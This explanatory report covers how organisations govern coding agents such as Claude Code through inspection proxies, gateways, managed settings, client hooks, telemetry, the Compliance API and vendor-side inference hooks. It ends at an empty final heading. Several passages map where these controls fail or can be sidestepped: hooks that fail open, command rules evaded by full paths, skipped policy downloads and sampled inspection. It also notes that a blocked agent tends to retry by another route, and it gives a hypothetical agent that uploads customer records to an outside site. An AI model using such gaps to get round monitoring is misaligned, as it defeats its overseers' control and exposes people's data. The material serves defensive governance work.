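# Inspection proxies and built-in vendor controls for governing coding agents

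## What a coding agent sends and where it can be inspected

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read files, edit code and run commands until it has finished the task a developer gave it. Widely used agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The agent often runs on the developer's laptop, with the developer's permissions, while the model runs on a vendor's computers. The agent therefore has to keep sending material from the laptop to the model, so an employer has to consider both what leaves the laptop and what the agent does on it.

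Organisations have two broad ways to govern a coding agent. They can put an inspection proxy, which is any server that reads the traffic and can block or change it, between the agent and the model. Or they can use the controls the vendor builds into the product. These are managed settings, which an administrator sets and a developer cannot override; hooks, which run a check at fixed moments; and audit records. Choosing between the two requires some knowledge of what the agent sends and when.

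### The agent loop

The agent starts by sending the model an inference request, which contains the developer's instruction, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text for the developer or with a tool call, which is a request for the agent to do something, such as read a file or run a command. The agent carries out the tool call on the machine and puts the output, called the tool result, into the next inference request. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code.

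In the recorded sessions behind *TraceLab* (2026), one instruction to a coding agent led on average to around 8 inference requests and 11 tool calls. An average session had more than 9 instructions and therefore some seventy inference requests, most of which followed a tool result rather than something a person typed. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users working on open-source projects, found that the ratio of input text to output text was about 21 times that of chatbot use, so most of the text an inspector would have to read is leaving the company.

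*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's agent puts into a request. The standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any project instructions, and the current directory and shell all come before the developer's own message. Even the first request therefore reveals something about the machine (the directory path in Bolin's example contains his user name). After a tool call, the next request repeats all of this and adds the call and its output.

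As of January 2026, Codex resent the whole conversation with every request, so the total amount sent grew with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that this spares OpenAI from storing the conversation between requests, which suits customers under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the vendor keeps none of their data. A file that enters the conversation will normally be sent again with each later request. When a conversation grows too long, however, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that only OpenAI's servers can decode. Some of the model's reasoning is also sent encrypted. A proxy can read the original messages as they pass, but not the encrypted items.

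### An example session

A developer tells the agent to fix a bug in the program that imports customer orders (moment 1). The model returns a tool call to read a sample file in the project (moment 2). The file is a real export with customers' names and addresses, which a colleague copied in for testing. The agent sends the file's text to the model as a tool result (moment 3). The model then returns a shell command that would upload the file to an outside website that checks file formats (moment 4). The agent runs the command (moment 5).

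The records leave the company twice. At moment 3 they go to the model vendor, with which the company presumably has a contract. At moment 5 the command sends them to an unknown party over its own connection, which does not pass through the model.

This can happen without an attacker. *Controlling Claude Code in the Enterprise* (Wang, 2026), an article for TrueFoundry, describes a similar hypothetical accident in which an agent debugging a login flow connects to a production database, extracts personal data and perhaps sends a summary to the model provider in its next request. TrueFoundry sells gateways and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the scenario is plausible because the agent can run any command that the developer could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

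### Where an organisation can look

**On the device**, the instruction, the file, the command and its output are all in plain text. A client hook, which is a script or web call that the agent runs at fixed moments, can act on that text. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. Blocking a call does not end the session. The model receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries another approach, so a rule against one command may leave other commands that do the same thing. The device also shows which program opened a connection, which can only be inferred from a server elsewhere. However, the developer is using the device and may be able to change the settings, so the value of inspecting there depends largely on how far an administrator can lock them.

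**At the network edge**, where the company's traffic leaves for the internet, an observer can't read the content by default because the agent connects to the model over TLS, the encryption used for https web addresses. The observer can still see the destination and the size and timing of the messages, which can reveal information about the content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used the lengths of streamed tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. However, this is an attack technique, and a company could hardly base a rule about customer records on it.

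To read the content, the organisation needs a TLS-inspecting proxy. It works as follows.

1. An administrator installs the proxy's own root certificate on every device.
2. When the agent connects to the model provider, the proxy answers in the provider's place with a certificate that it has signed itself. The device accepts this, because it trusts the installed root.
3. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider and passes the messages across. Between the two connections it holds them in plain text, and can read or stop them.

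*HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first posted in March 2017, describes HTTPS interception as a man-in-the-middle attack, which in this case the administrator carries out on purpose. The agent can then verify only its connection to the proxy. It has to trust the proxy to check the real server, and the alert cites research in which many products did not do so properly. That finding is old, but any proxy that intercepts HTTPS creates this dependence. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) records that the US National Security Agency also issued an advisory on the risks.

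Anthropic states that Claude Code accepts such a proxy without further configuration once the root certificate is in the operating system's trust store, provided that the installed version can read that store. This method is attractive because the proxy also reads web traffic unrelated to models. According to Canale and Soulis, network discovery does not show which process is behind a connection, so an approved agent and a home-made script that call the same provider look alike. They add that it misses laptops outside the corporate network unless they carry a proxy client, and that it does not detect models running on the laptop itself.

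**A gateway** is an inspection proxy that the administrator configures the agent to call instead of the provider. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which can therefore read requests and replies without impersonating the provider. In the usual arrangement that Anthropic describes, each developer holds a credential for the gateway, and the gateway holds the one credential for the provider. The gateway carries only model traffic. Claude Code still contacts Anthropic directly for version checks and downloads, and commands that the agent runs make their own connections. Canale and Soulis also point out that most agents let the user switch to another address with a single environment variable.

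**The vendor's servers** must receive the text of every inference request to run the model, wherever the laptop is. Since August 2026, Anthropic has offered some customers inference hooks, which let the customer's own server allow or deny a request before the model starts. When the agent works on a laptop, the vendor learns what a command did only from the output that comes back. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, when a session runs in Anthropic's cloud, the company's repository goes onto a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and all outbound traffic passes through a proxy there. The files and commands in that session then can't be inspected on the laptop or the office network.

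**A tool server** handles some of an agent's tool calls. Many agents reach databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server, or a gateway in front of it, can read the tool's name, the arguments and the result, and can refuse the call. According to Wang, TrueFoundry's product runs one check before the tool executes and another after it returns, and a call that fails the first check never reaches the database. But an agent reads local files and runs shell commands with its own tools, and those calls don't pass through an MCP server.

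**Audit records** come afterwards. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine and keeps it for 30 days by default. Anthropic also keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard. Its Enterprise plan includes access to a Compliance API, an interface for retrieving activity records and transcripts. The operational telemetry that Claude Code sends to Anthropic contains no code or file paths, so it would not help identify which records left at moment 3.

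The table applies this to the example session, assuming that the agent runs on a laptop and uses its built-in tools.

| Place | Moments it can read | Where it could stop the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | 1 to 5 | Before the agent opens the file, or before it runs the command |
| Network edge, no decryption | None; destinations only | At moment 5, by blocking the outside address |
| TLS-inspecting proxy | 1 to 4, and 5 if the upload is web traffic that passes the proxy | At moments 3, 4 and 5 |
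| Gateway | 1 to 4 | At moment 3, or at 4 if it also checks replies |
| Vendor's servers | 1 to 4 | At moment 3, with inference hooks |
| Tool server | None | Nowhere |
| Audit records | Up to all five, afterwards | Nowhere |

If the records were in a database behind an MCP server, the row for the tool server would change. A refusal at moment 2 would then keep the records from leaving the database, which no check on model traffic can do once the query has run.

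### What "governance" covers

Vendors use the word "proxy" for at least five jobs, and a product bought for one of them may do little for the others.

Data loss prevention (DLP) detects sensitive data on its way out and blocks, masks or replaces it. The check has to happen inline, before the text reaches its destination, so each request waits while the inspector checks it. With about seventy requests in a session, this delay recurs often.

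Limiting actions is a separate problem, because an agent can do harm without sending data out. Wang gives the examples of an agent that applies an infrastructure change to test it, or deletes a branch to tidy up. A DLP filter would not flag either. The control has to run where the action happens, on the device or at the tool server, or catch the tool call in the model's reply.

Limits on models and spending fit well at a gateway, since every call that costs money passes through it. Wang argues for limiting tool calls instead of prompts, because a developer might send five prompts an hour while the agent makes five thousand tool calls. That is a thousand calls per prompt, compared with an average of 11 in *TraceLab*. Runaway loops do happen, and Bolin allows for hundreds of calls in one turn, but Wang's figure describes an accident and should not be used for planning. The agent itself can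 also enforce caps. Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code's loop has one cap on turns and one on dollars, both off by default.

A gateway that issues a credential to each person can also attribute each agent's requests to a developer. If all requests reach the provider under one shared credential, the provider cannot use it to tell the developers apart.

Records for an audit or a lawsuit have to outlast the session and survive any attempt by the developer to delete them. A text file in the developer's home directory is weak evidence on both counts, and 30 days is a short retention period for litigation. TrueFoundry does better by keeping its log outside the developer's machine. However, it writes the log separately from the request and lets requests through when the log queue is down, which favours uninterrupted work over an immediate record. Keeping such records also conflicts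 with keeping data inside the company, because a full transcript of the example session contains the customer records, and archiving it creates another copy of them.

### The two positions

Companies that sell gateways argue that coding agents lack the controls an enterprise needs. Wang wrote in May 2026 that "Claude Code has no native enterprise controls". *Claude Code Enterprise Governance* (2026), published on 29 July by Airia, another seller, called the product's enterprise features nascent and advised customers against waiting for Anthropic to build more. The sellers' better argument is about where checks happen. Developers who approved each step could stop the agent and see what it was doing. Agents now take most steps without approval, so the check should move to a place that one team owns and the agent's user cannot switch off. Wang adds that a gateway tied to the company's sign-in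 system cuts off a departing employee without anyone editing a file on a laptop.

Anthropic says the controls are built in. According to its *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, managed settings take precedence over a developer's own configuration and govern which tools, commands, servers and network destinations the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), published on 5 August, a week after Airia's article, promised one inspection point for Claude Code, chat and Anthropic's other Enterprise products. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that, until that day, its only native inline enforcement was Claude Code's client-side hooks. Wang's flat denial therefore went too far, since a native control did exist, but the sellers had reason to complain that it ran on the developer's machine.

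Both sides have a commercial interest. TrueFoundry and Airia each end their articles by inviting the reader to book a call about the product that fills the gap they describe. Airia's list of five governance requirements begins with routing traffic through a gateway, which specifies a product rather than a function, so a buyer who accepts the list has already agreed to buy a gateway. Anthropic uses controls to sell its larger plans. Its comparison for customers considering a move from Console accounts to Enterprise lists features such as restricting MCP servers and forcing the agent into a sandbox as available on Enterprise but without a native interface on Console. Inference hooks, which are in beta, are available only to Enterprise customers. A gateway can also make it easier to use a competitor's models. TrueFoundry advertises one gateway for every model, while Anthropic does not support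 routing Claude Code to models other than its own.

In practice the positions overlap. Inference hooks can send their queries to the servers of outside security firms, such as Netskope and Zscaler, and Anthropic ships its own gateway inside Claude Code for customers to run themselves. Anthropic argues that its gateway is easier to maintain because Claude Code's headers and request fields change from release to release, and anyone else's gateway needs new forwarding rules each time. It says it does not endorse, maintain or audit other companies' gateways.

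## Claude Code's built-in settings, telemetry and audit records

Claude Code's managed settings and client hooks can stop the agent from reading a file or running a command. The telemetry export and the Compliance API only produce records for later review. Anthropic revises all of these often, so the details here date from October and November 2026 unless otherwise noted, and several depend on the installed version of Claude Code.

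### How managed settings reach a machine

A developer can keep a personal settings file that covers every project on the machine. A project can also have its own file, but according to Anthropic, colleagues get it only if somebody commits it to version control. Managed settings override both. Anthropic's *Managed settings* lists four ways to deliver them, given here in order of priority.

1. An administrator writes the policy in the claude.ai console. Claude Code downloads it at startup and checks for changes every hour. This route requires a Team or Enterprise plan.
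2. Device-management software sets a policy in the operating system, through a configuration profile on macOS or a machine-wide registry key on Windows.
3. The company's deployment tools place a file called `managed-settings.json` in a system folder.
4. On Windows, Claude Code can read a registry key in the user's own area. The user can edit that key, so it counts only when no administrator's policy is present.

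By default, Claude Code uses the highest-priority source that contains any policy and ignores the rest, apart from a few settings that it reads from every administrator's source. For example, suppose a company has put a strict policy file on every laptop, and an administrator later uses the console to set one harmless option. The console outranks the file, so most of the file stops applying. Claude Code gives no warning, and the developer would have to run `/status` to see that the file was skipped. From version 2.1.242, an administrator can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

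The console route and the two on-device routes also cover different sessions. The table includes two products related to Claude Code: Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app that runs on Claude Code, and Claude Tag, which works in an organisation's chat channels.

| Session | Console policy applies | On-device policy applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop, signed in with a Team or Enterprise account | Yes | Yes, but by default the console policy displaces most of it |
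| Laptop, with a custom model address or a cloud provider set in the shell | No | Yes |
| Automated job that uses an API key from the Claude Console | No | Yes, if the company puts a file on that machine |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Cowork on the laptop | No | Yes, unless it runs in a full virtual machine |
| Claude Tag session hosted by Anthropic | No | No |

The second row affects organisations that want both native controls and a gateway. Connecting Claude Code to another company's gateway usually requires a custom address, and if that address is set in the developer's shell, Claude Code doesn't download the console policy. The organisation then has to put its policy on the device. Anthropic's gateway avoids this problem because it delivers managed settings itself.

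It is less clear whether the console can give different teams different policies. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* said that everyone in an organisation receives the same policy. On 29 November, Anthropic was offering Enterprise customers a separate policy for each group, so this may have just changed.

### What the settings can fix

Permission rules allow a tool call, deny it, or make Claude Code ask the developer first. An administrator can deny specific commands and reads of specific paths, and turn off the mode in which the agent works without asking. Managed settings can also restrict the models, model providers and MCP servers that Claude Code uses, and require developers to sign in to the company's organisation. Managed settings can install hooks and limit which network addresses commands can reach from a sandbox, a restricted environment on the machine.

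Many of these settings are less strict than they look. A developer can add entries to the list of permitted actions unless the administrator also sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's rules. The administrator's choice of model is only a default, which a developer can change for one session. To restrict the choice, the administrator has to supply a list of available models.

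Command rules have a more basic limit, because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl`, a common program for transferring data over the web, does not match when `curl` is called by its full path or from inside another shell command. The model could produce one of these variants simply by retrying a blocked command. Anthropic recommends restricting the sandbox's network access to a managed list of domains, which doesn't depend on how the model writes the command.

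Claude Code has safeguards against some administrator mistakes. If a policy file is not valid JSON, the format these files use, Claude Code refuses to start. If a lock has an unreadable value, versions from 2.1.282 treat it as switched on. But if an administrator makes the policy file readable only by the root account, and no other administrator's policy is present, every session starts without the policy.

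### Enforcement on the developer's device

Almost all of this depends on Claude Code itself, running on the developer's computer. The console policy comes from Anthropic's servers, but the program on the laptop has to fetch and apply it. There are small exceptions, such as claude.ai's check of an organisation's list of permitted plugin sources when someone adds a source there, which happens regardless of what the laptop does.

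Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and states that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. For example, as the table above shows, if a developer exports a custom model address or selects a cloud provider in the shell, the session starts without fetching the console policy.

By default, if Claude Code can't download a fresh policy, it continues with the last one it received, and a machine that has never received one continues without any. Even when the download works, there can be a short period at first launch before the restrictions take effect. The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code exit if the download fails, but it doesn't cover sessions that skip the download, because they don't wait for it. Anthropic can also require the policy before a session starts for some Team and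 Enterprise logins.

For stronger enforcement, Anthropic recommends on-device settings on machines enrolled in device management, where the operating system can prevent the user from changing the file. An on-device list of allowed providers can also block sessions that would send traffic to any other provider. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can still edit the policy, and the company then relies on its management software to restore it.

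Even a perfectly protected policy applies only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid it by calling the model from another program. Managed settings are therefore a good defence against accidents and the agent's own choices, but a much weaker one against a developer who wants to get round them.

### Client hooks

A client hook lets the company add its own check. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that stops the agent from deleting a folder and everything in it.

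1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Before running it, Claude Code triggers an event called `PreToolUse`.
2. Claude Code compares the call with the hook's conditions. This hook applies to the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and only to commands that begin with `rm`. For any other call the script does not start.
3. Claude Code runs the company's script and passes it the details of the call, including the full command.
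4. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns a denial with a reason. Had it returned nothing, the normal permission rules would have decided.
5. Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason.

The check can be a local script, a web request to a company server, a call to an MCP tool, a question to a Claude model, or a second agent that investigates before it answers. If hooks disagree about a call, any denial blocks it.

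What a hook can do depends on when it runs. When the developer submits an instruction, a hook can block it but can't rewrite it. Before a tool call, a hook can deny the call, refer it to the developer or change its arguments. After the call, a hook can replace the result before the model receives it. A company could use this last option for data loss prevention on the laptop, masking customers' names while letting the agent continue with the rest of the file, but it has to supply the software that recognises the names.

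Hooks also miss some actions. In Anthropic's example, a hook that protects a secrets file from the agent's Write and Edit tools doesn't run if the agent writes to the file with a shell command. On Windows, the agent may use PowerShell instead of Bash, and a hook that names only Bash doesn't run then. When a developer mentions a file with an @ sign in an instruction, Claude Code inserts the contents without a tool call, so a hook on file reads doesn't run either. A permission rule that denies reading the file covers that case, and administrators can also turn the insertion off. Anthropic advises using permission rules for hard limits because the filter that selects commands for a hook is "best-effort".

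#### When a hook fails

Most hooks fail open, meaning that if the hook fails, the action goes ahead unchecked. The tool call continues if the path to the script is mistyped, the script crashes, the company's server is unreachable or returns an error, or the hook exceeds its time limit (600 seconds for most events). A script has to exit with code 2 to block the call. Unix programs conventionally report failure with code 1, but Claude Code treats 1 as an error in the hook and lets the call continue.

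From version 2.1.295, an administrator can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run scripts or make web requests, so that a failed check before a tool call stops the call. A company that uses hooks to enforce policy should set this and test it by removing the script and checking that the agent stops.

The setting works less well for a hook that masks results. The hook runs after the tool has produced its output, and Anthropic says that in programs built on its agent kit, the model receives the hook's failure as feedback. If the hook times out, Claude Code keeps the original result. A masking hook that breaks may therefore let unmasked text reach the model. It would be safer for a hook to scan the file before the agent reads it, and deny the read if the scan finds personal data or fails.

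Programs built on the kit also differ in how they handle errors in checks that run before a tool call. If a check written as a function inside the program crashes, the call continues by default, but if the check times out, Claude Code blocks the call.

A developer can't turn off an administrator's hooks from their own settings. But the hooks are part of the managed settings, so a session that isn't covered by those settings won't run them. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the developer to approve any hook that comes from the console, and exits if the developer refuses.

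### The OpenTelemetry export

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending measurements and logs to a monitoring system. Claude Code can use it to report its activity to a collector the customer chooses. This reporting is off by default and is separate from the operational telemetry that goes to Anthropic.

Claude Code logs an event each time the developer submits an instruction, a request goes to the model, a tool call is permitted or refused, or a tool finishes. Other events cover MCP connections, hooks, sign-ins and changes of permission mode. All events that follow from a single instruction share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did in response. An event added in version 2.1.274 records which managed policy a session is running under, which would help an administrator find the displaced policy files described earlier.

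By default, the events leave out most of the content. The collector receives the length of an instruction but not its text, and the model's reply is redacted. For a tool call, the collector receives the tool's name, how long the call took, whether it succeeded, and the size of its input and output, but not the command or the file's path. Anthropic provides separate switches to include instructions, replies, tool arguments and tool output, and another to export the whole body of each request. Even with these switches on, the record can be incomplete, because Claude Code cuts a single tool argument at 512 characters and most other content at 60 KB unless the customer changes the limit.

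Turning on the switches makes the log more useful but riskier to store, because it may then contain the same secrets as the session. Anthropic advises enabling tool details only if the company has approved the collector to hold such content.

Claude Code ignores any variables in a repository's own settings files that would turn the telemetry export on, choose where it goes or add content to it. Otherwise, a developer who cloned a stranger's repository could have their instructions and the agent's output sent to a server the stranger chose. A repository can still turn off a type of telemetry unless managed settings or the developer's launch environment fix the variable that controls it. An administrator who wants a reliable log should therefore set both the exporter and the destination address in managed settings.

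Managed settings also prevent developers from overriding the address of the telemetry collector. When an administrator sets the collector's general address there, Claude Code removes any separate address a developer has set for only logs or only metrics. Before version 2.1.217, it kept those separate addresses, so a developer could redirect part of the data.

Claude Code's events include a developer's email address when the developer signs in with a Claude account. When the developer uses a plain API key, or the company bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the events identify only the installation and the session, so the company has to add the developer's name itself. Claude Code sends only raw events, so someone at the company, or a product it buys, has to spot any problems in them.

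### The Compliance API

Claude Code sends telemetry from the developer's laptop, while the Compliance API returns records that Anthropic holds. Customers therefore don't need a collector to get these records, and developers can't remove them by deleting a local file.

The interface served Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, before it covered coding sessions. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic extended it to the Claude Platform, which customers use to call the models from their own software. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* describes a feed of events such as logins, new API keys and file downloads. The feed excluded anything that passed between a user and a model, so it could show that someone had created a key but not what they did with it. It began only when the customer enabled it and included no earlier events.

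On 11 August 2026 Anthropic opened a beta that added Claude Code sessions from the command line and the desktop app, for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists what each session record holds:

- the developer's prompts and the model's responses
- the content of tool calls, with the qualification "web and MCP"
- the content of skills (reusable instructions for the agent) and of artifacts, captured as text
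- a verified user ID and email address, the organisation's ID, IDs for the session and each message, and timestamps

The qualification on tool calls matters because a coding agent does most of its work through built-in tools that read local files and run shell commands, which are neither web nor MCP calls. The record may still include them, since Anthropic also describes it more broadly as including "tool activity". Before buying, a customer can check by having the agent read a test file and run a harmless command, and then retrieving the transcript.

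The beta excluded Claude Code on the web and Claude Code used through the Claude Platform. It also excluded sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, through which those companies supply Claude to their customers.

These exclusions probably still held in late November, though the evidence is better for some than for others. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* confirmed on 25 August that prompts and responses were unavailable for the Claude Platform. By 24 November Anthropic had documented how to list and read "local" sessions, which it defined as those run on a user's computer in a Claude app while signed in with the organisation's account. That definition excludes web sessions, which don't run on the user's computer, and sessions through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry, which involve no Claude account. Anthropic could cover them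 by another route, so a customer who depends on one of them should ask Anthropic.

The definition also leaves out developers who use a personal account or a separate API key. Managed settings can require the company's login, so the audit record depends partly on that client-side control. The company can still compare Compliance API records with its own telemetry. A session that appears in the Compliance API but not in the telemetry probably ran on a machine where the managed settings did not apply.

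### The controls in the example session

In the earlier example, customer records reach the model vendor and then an outside website. Built-in controls could have stopped either transfer if someone had configured them to do so.

| Control | Effect | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that denies reading a path | Stops the agent before it opens the file | The administrator knew where such files would be |
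| Hook that scans the file before a read | Stops the agent before it opens the file | The company supplies a detector and sets the hook to block on failure |
| Hook that masks the result | Keeps the names out of the next request | The hook works every time |
| Rule that denies `curl` | May stop the upload | The model writes the command in the expected form |
| Sandbox with a managed list of domains | Stops the upload | The command has to run inside the sandbox |
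| OpenTelemetry, default content | Records that a file read and a command took place | The export is on |
| OpenTelemetry with tool details | Also records the file's path and the upload command | The company accepts sensitive content in its logs |
| Compliance API | Records the instruction and the model's replies, and perhaps the tool calls | The session is of a type that the beta covers |

The path rule is the simplest of these, but it would probably have failed here, because an administrator is unlikely to have predicted where a colleague would copy the export. Only the two scanning hooks check the file's contents. The sandbox seems to offer the most protection for the effort, because an administrator can set it up without knowing about the file and it covers every command that runs inside it, but it wouldn't keep the records from reaching the model vendor.

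### The claim that there are no native controls

All of this counts against Wang's claim of "no native enterprise controls", and even other security companies build on those controls. Cato Networks' *Advanced Configuration for Claude Code* shows administrators how to use Anthropic's policy file to set which models people can use, which commands the agent can run and which files it can read. Airia, which sells a gateway, is on Anthropic's August list of companies whose products read the Compliance API.

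However, Wang wrote in May, three months before the Compliance API covered Claude Code. A narrower version of the claim is also still reasonable. Claude Code lets a company check content at certain points, but the settings and hooks described here do not include a detector for customer records, and a hook that fails lets the action through unless an administrator changes the default. Buying an Enterprise plan alone does not protect the file in the example.

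Gateway sellers reply that after-the-fact records prevent nothing, which is correct for telemetry and the Compliance API. The same list describes the integration from Nightfall AI, a data loss prevention company, as "Monitor-only". By the time an alert arrives, the customer records have left. The audit records are still useful, since a company that has lost data needs to know whose data it was and where it went.

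The reply fails as an argument against native controls in general, because permission rules, hooks and the sandbox all act before the loss. The sellers' complaint about where those controls run is stronger for unmanaged laptops. On a managed laptop whose user has no administrator rights, a blocking hook is hard to remove and can inspect a file before any of it leaves the machine, which a gateway can't do. On an unmanaged laptop, the developer can avoid the hook by changing one variable. A gateway doesn't automatically fix this, since the same developer may be able to point the agent back at the provider, but the company can at least issue credentials that work only through the gateway. Anthropic is trying to solve the same problem with inference hooks, which move the check to its own servers.

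## Anthropic's inference hooks: inspection on the vendor's servers

Anthropic launched inference hooks for Claude Enterprise on 5 August 2026. They let a server the customer chooses allow or deny each request before the model runs.

Inference hooks combine features of an inspection proxy and built-in controls. Anthropic runs the checkpoint, but the customer, or a security company it pays, runs the server that decides what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, the check doesn't rely on anything installed on employees' devices, so changing a settings file on a laptop doesn't affect it.

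Security companies have quickly connected their products. Palo Alto Networks (2026) tells customers to enter its service's address and an access key in Claude's settings, after which their existing DLP policies apply to Claude. TrueFoundry, the gateway seller that published Wang's article, now lets its gateway answer the hooks, so customers can apply the rules they wrote for gateway traffic to requests that don't pass through the gateway.

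*Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) compares this arrangement with what other vendors offered in mid-August. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had inline filters that the customer configured and the platform ran, and OpenAI had no inline control for ChatGPT Enterprise. Levi knew of no other leading model vendor that let a customer's server make decisions about traffic inside the vendor's own infrastructure. The review is a close reading of Anthropic's documentation and reports no tests.

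Anthropic launched the hooks as a beta. It had removed the beta notice from its documentation by November, but its *Release notes* (2026) list the hooks on 5 November among new Enterprise controls, "several in beta", without identifying which ones. The details below date from November 2026 unless noted.

### The request and the verdict

Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* sets out the exchange, which for a Claude Code session works as follows.

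1. Claude Code sends an inference request to Anthropic as usual.
2. Anthropic sends the conversation so far to the customer's server in a signed HTTPS request.
3. The server verifies the signature, checks the content against the customer's policy and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is allow, the model runs. If it is deny, the developer sees the server's reason, followed by a standard message that an administrator can edit.

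Anthropic's launch post describes a "signed WebSocket connection", a channel that stays open for messages in both directions. The documentation instead describes an ordinary HTTPS request for each check, and anyone building a server should follow the documentation.

Each request for a verdict contains:

- the type of event
- identifiers for the request, the organisation and, where there is one, the session
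- the user's ID and email address, if Anthropic has them
- the application, such as `claude-code`, and the model
- the conversation, including tool calls with their arguments, tool results and text extracted from attachments

The conversation sent to the server leaves out system prompts, tool definitions, the model's hidden reasoning and the raw bytes of files, but it includes the text of files the agent has read. Some of the other fields are unreliable. Anthropic warns against basing a security decision on the application's name alone, and the program on the laptop supplies the session identifier for Claude Code.

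Anthropic doesn't shorten the conversation before sending it. In September it gave 10 MB as the upper limit. By November it was saying that the protocol allows requests of up to 64 MiB, but that the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) keeps them under about 10 MB in practice.

The customer's server must be reachable from the public internet, because Anthropic refuses to connect to private addresses. The signature lets the server reject requests from anyone else. Anthropic computes it with HMAC-SHA256, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The message is the request's ID, timestamp and exact body, joined by full stops. The server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It accepts the request if the codes match and the timestamp is within five minutes of its own clock.

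The shortest valid verdict is `{"action": "allow"}`. A denial can include a reason of up to 500 characters for the developer and a reference of up to 50 characters, which Anthropic logs so that the customer can match the denial to its own records. Any reply other than HTTP status 200 with a readable verdict counts as a failure. If a server tries to deny a request with status 403, the usual code for "forbidden", Anthropic treats the reply as a failure and, under the default settings, lets the request through.

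Denying a request keeps its content from the model, but Anthropic still receives it because the check happens after the request reaches Anthropic's servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* incorrectly reported that blocked data "stays inside the enterprise perimeter". According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude product also stores prompts under its own retention rules whether or not hooks are on. On claude.ai, for example, a blocked message stays in the conversation.

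### Prompt events and tool-call events

The prompt event occurs before every inference request, so one instruction would trigger around eight checks, based on the average in *TraceLab*. These checks include tool results, so the customer's server can inspect a file's text before it reaches the model.

Levi considers this the most interesting property of the hooks because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions for the model in material the agent will read, such as a web page or support ticket. A filter that checks only what the developer typed would miss the planted text. The hook sends this text to the customer's server before the model can act on it, but the server still needs software that can recognise an attack.

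At launch the prompt event was the only one, and Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* still described a single event on 6 September. By 4 November Anthropic had added a tool-call event, which occurs when the model's reply contains tool calls, before any of them runs. Customers control it with the "Validate tool calls" setting, which is on by default in new configurations. It may be off in configurations created before the change, so those are worth checking.

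Such a company should also check that its server recognises tool-call events. Anthropic has advised developers from early on to have their servers return "allow" for any event type they don't recognise, so that new events don't cause errors. A server that was written to that advice in August and hasn't been updated since will approve every tool call without examining it.

The tool-call event contains the model's latest message and the tool calls in it, with their arguments. For a shell command, the arguments include the full text of the command. When the agent edits a file, the event should also include the new text, since it is an argument of the call. Each call also has a label for who runs or provides the tool. Claude Code's own tools and those from MCP servers it connects to directly from the laptop are both labeled "client", so the server that receives the event has to tell them apart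 by name.

One verdict covers all the tool calls in a reply. If a reply contains four harmless file reads and one forbidden command, the server has to allow all five or stop all five. A denial ends the reply with an error, whereas a client hook returns its reason to the model. Ending the reply makes it harder for the agent to work around a rule unprompted, but a false alarm will leave an unattended agent idle until somebody notices.

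A denied prompt is also awkward to recover from. Because Claude Code resends the conversation, including the denied content, a server that checks everything will deny the next request too. The developer has to use `/rewind` to return to the instruction that first brought the content in, or start over with `/clear`.

### Timeouts and partial rollouts

According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, administrators can set a timeout from 1 to 10,000 milliseconds, with a default of 5,000. The limit covers the whole exchange, including opening the connection. Anthropic retries once, after 100 milliseconds and within the same limit, but only if the connection attempt fails.

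In shadow mode, the server receives real traffic and returns verdicts, but Anthropic blocks nothing, so a company can find out how often its rules would stop legitimate work. Nammour (2026), in *Claude Inference Hooks*, recommends spending the first two weeks with a server that allows everything and logs the traffic, which achieves much the same thing.

An administrator can also have Anthropic inspect only a percentage of requests. Anthropic chooses at random, once per turn of the conversation, whether to inspect, so it may check one instruction and everything that follows from it but skip the next. If the choices are independent, a session of nine instructions at a 10% setting has a 39% chance of not being inspected at all (0.9 to the ninth power). Content from a skipped turn will still be in the conversation at the next inspected turn, but by then the model has processed it. Requests outside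 the percentage go ahead even if the company has chosen to block whatever it can't check.

Finally, administrators can limit inspection by role, either by excluding custom roles that the organisation has created or by inspecting only selected ones. The second option covers only members whose role type is set to "Custom roles". A member listed as User or Owner is not inspected even with a selected role, so a small trial may miss the administrator who is testing the feature.

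### Fail open or fail closed

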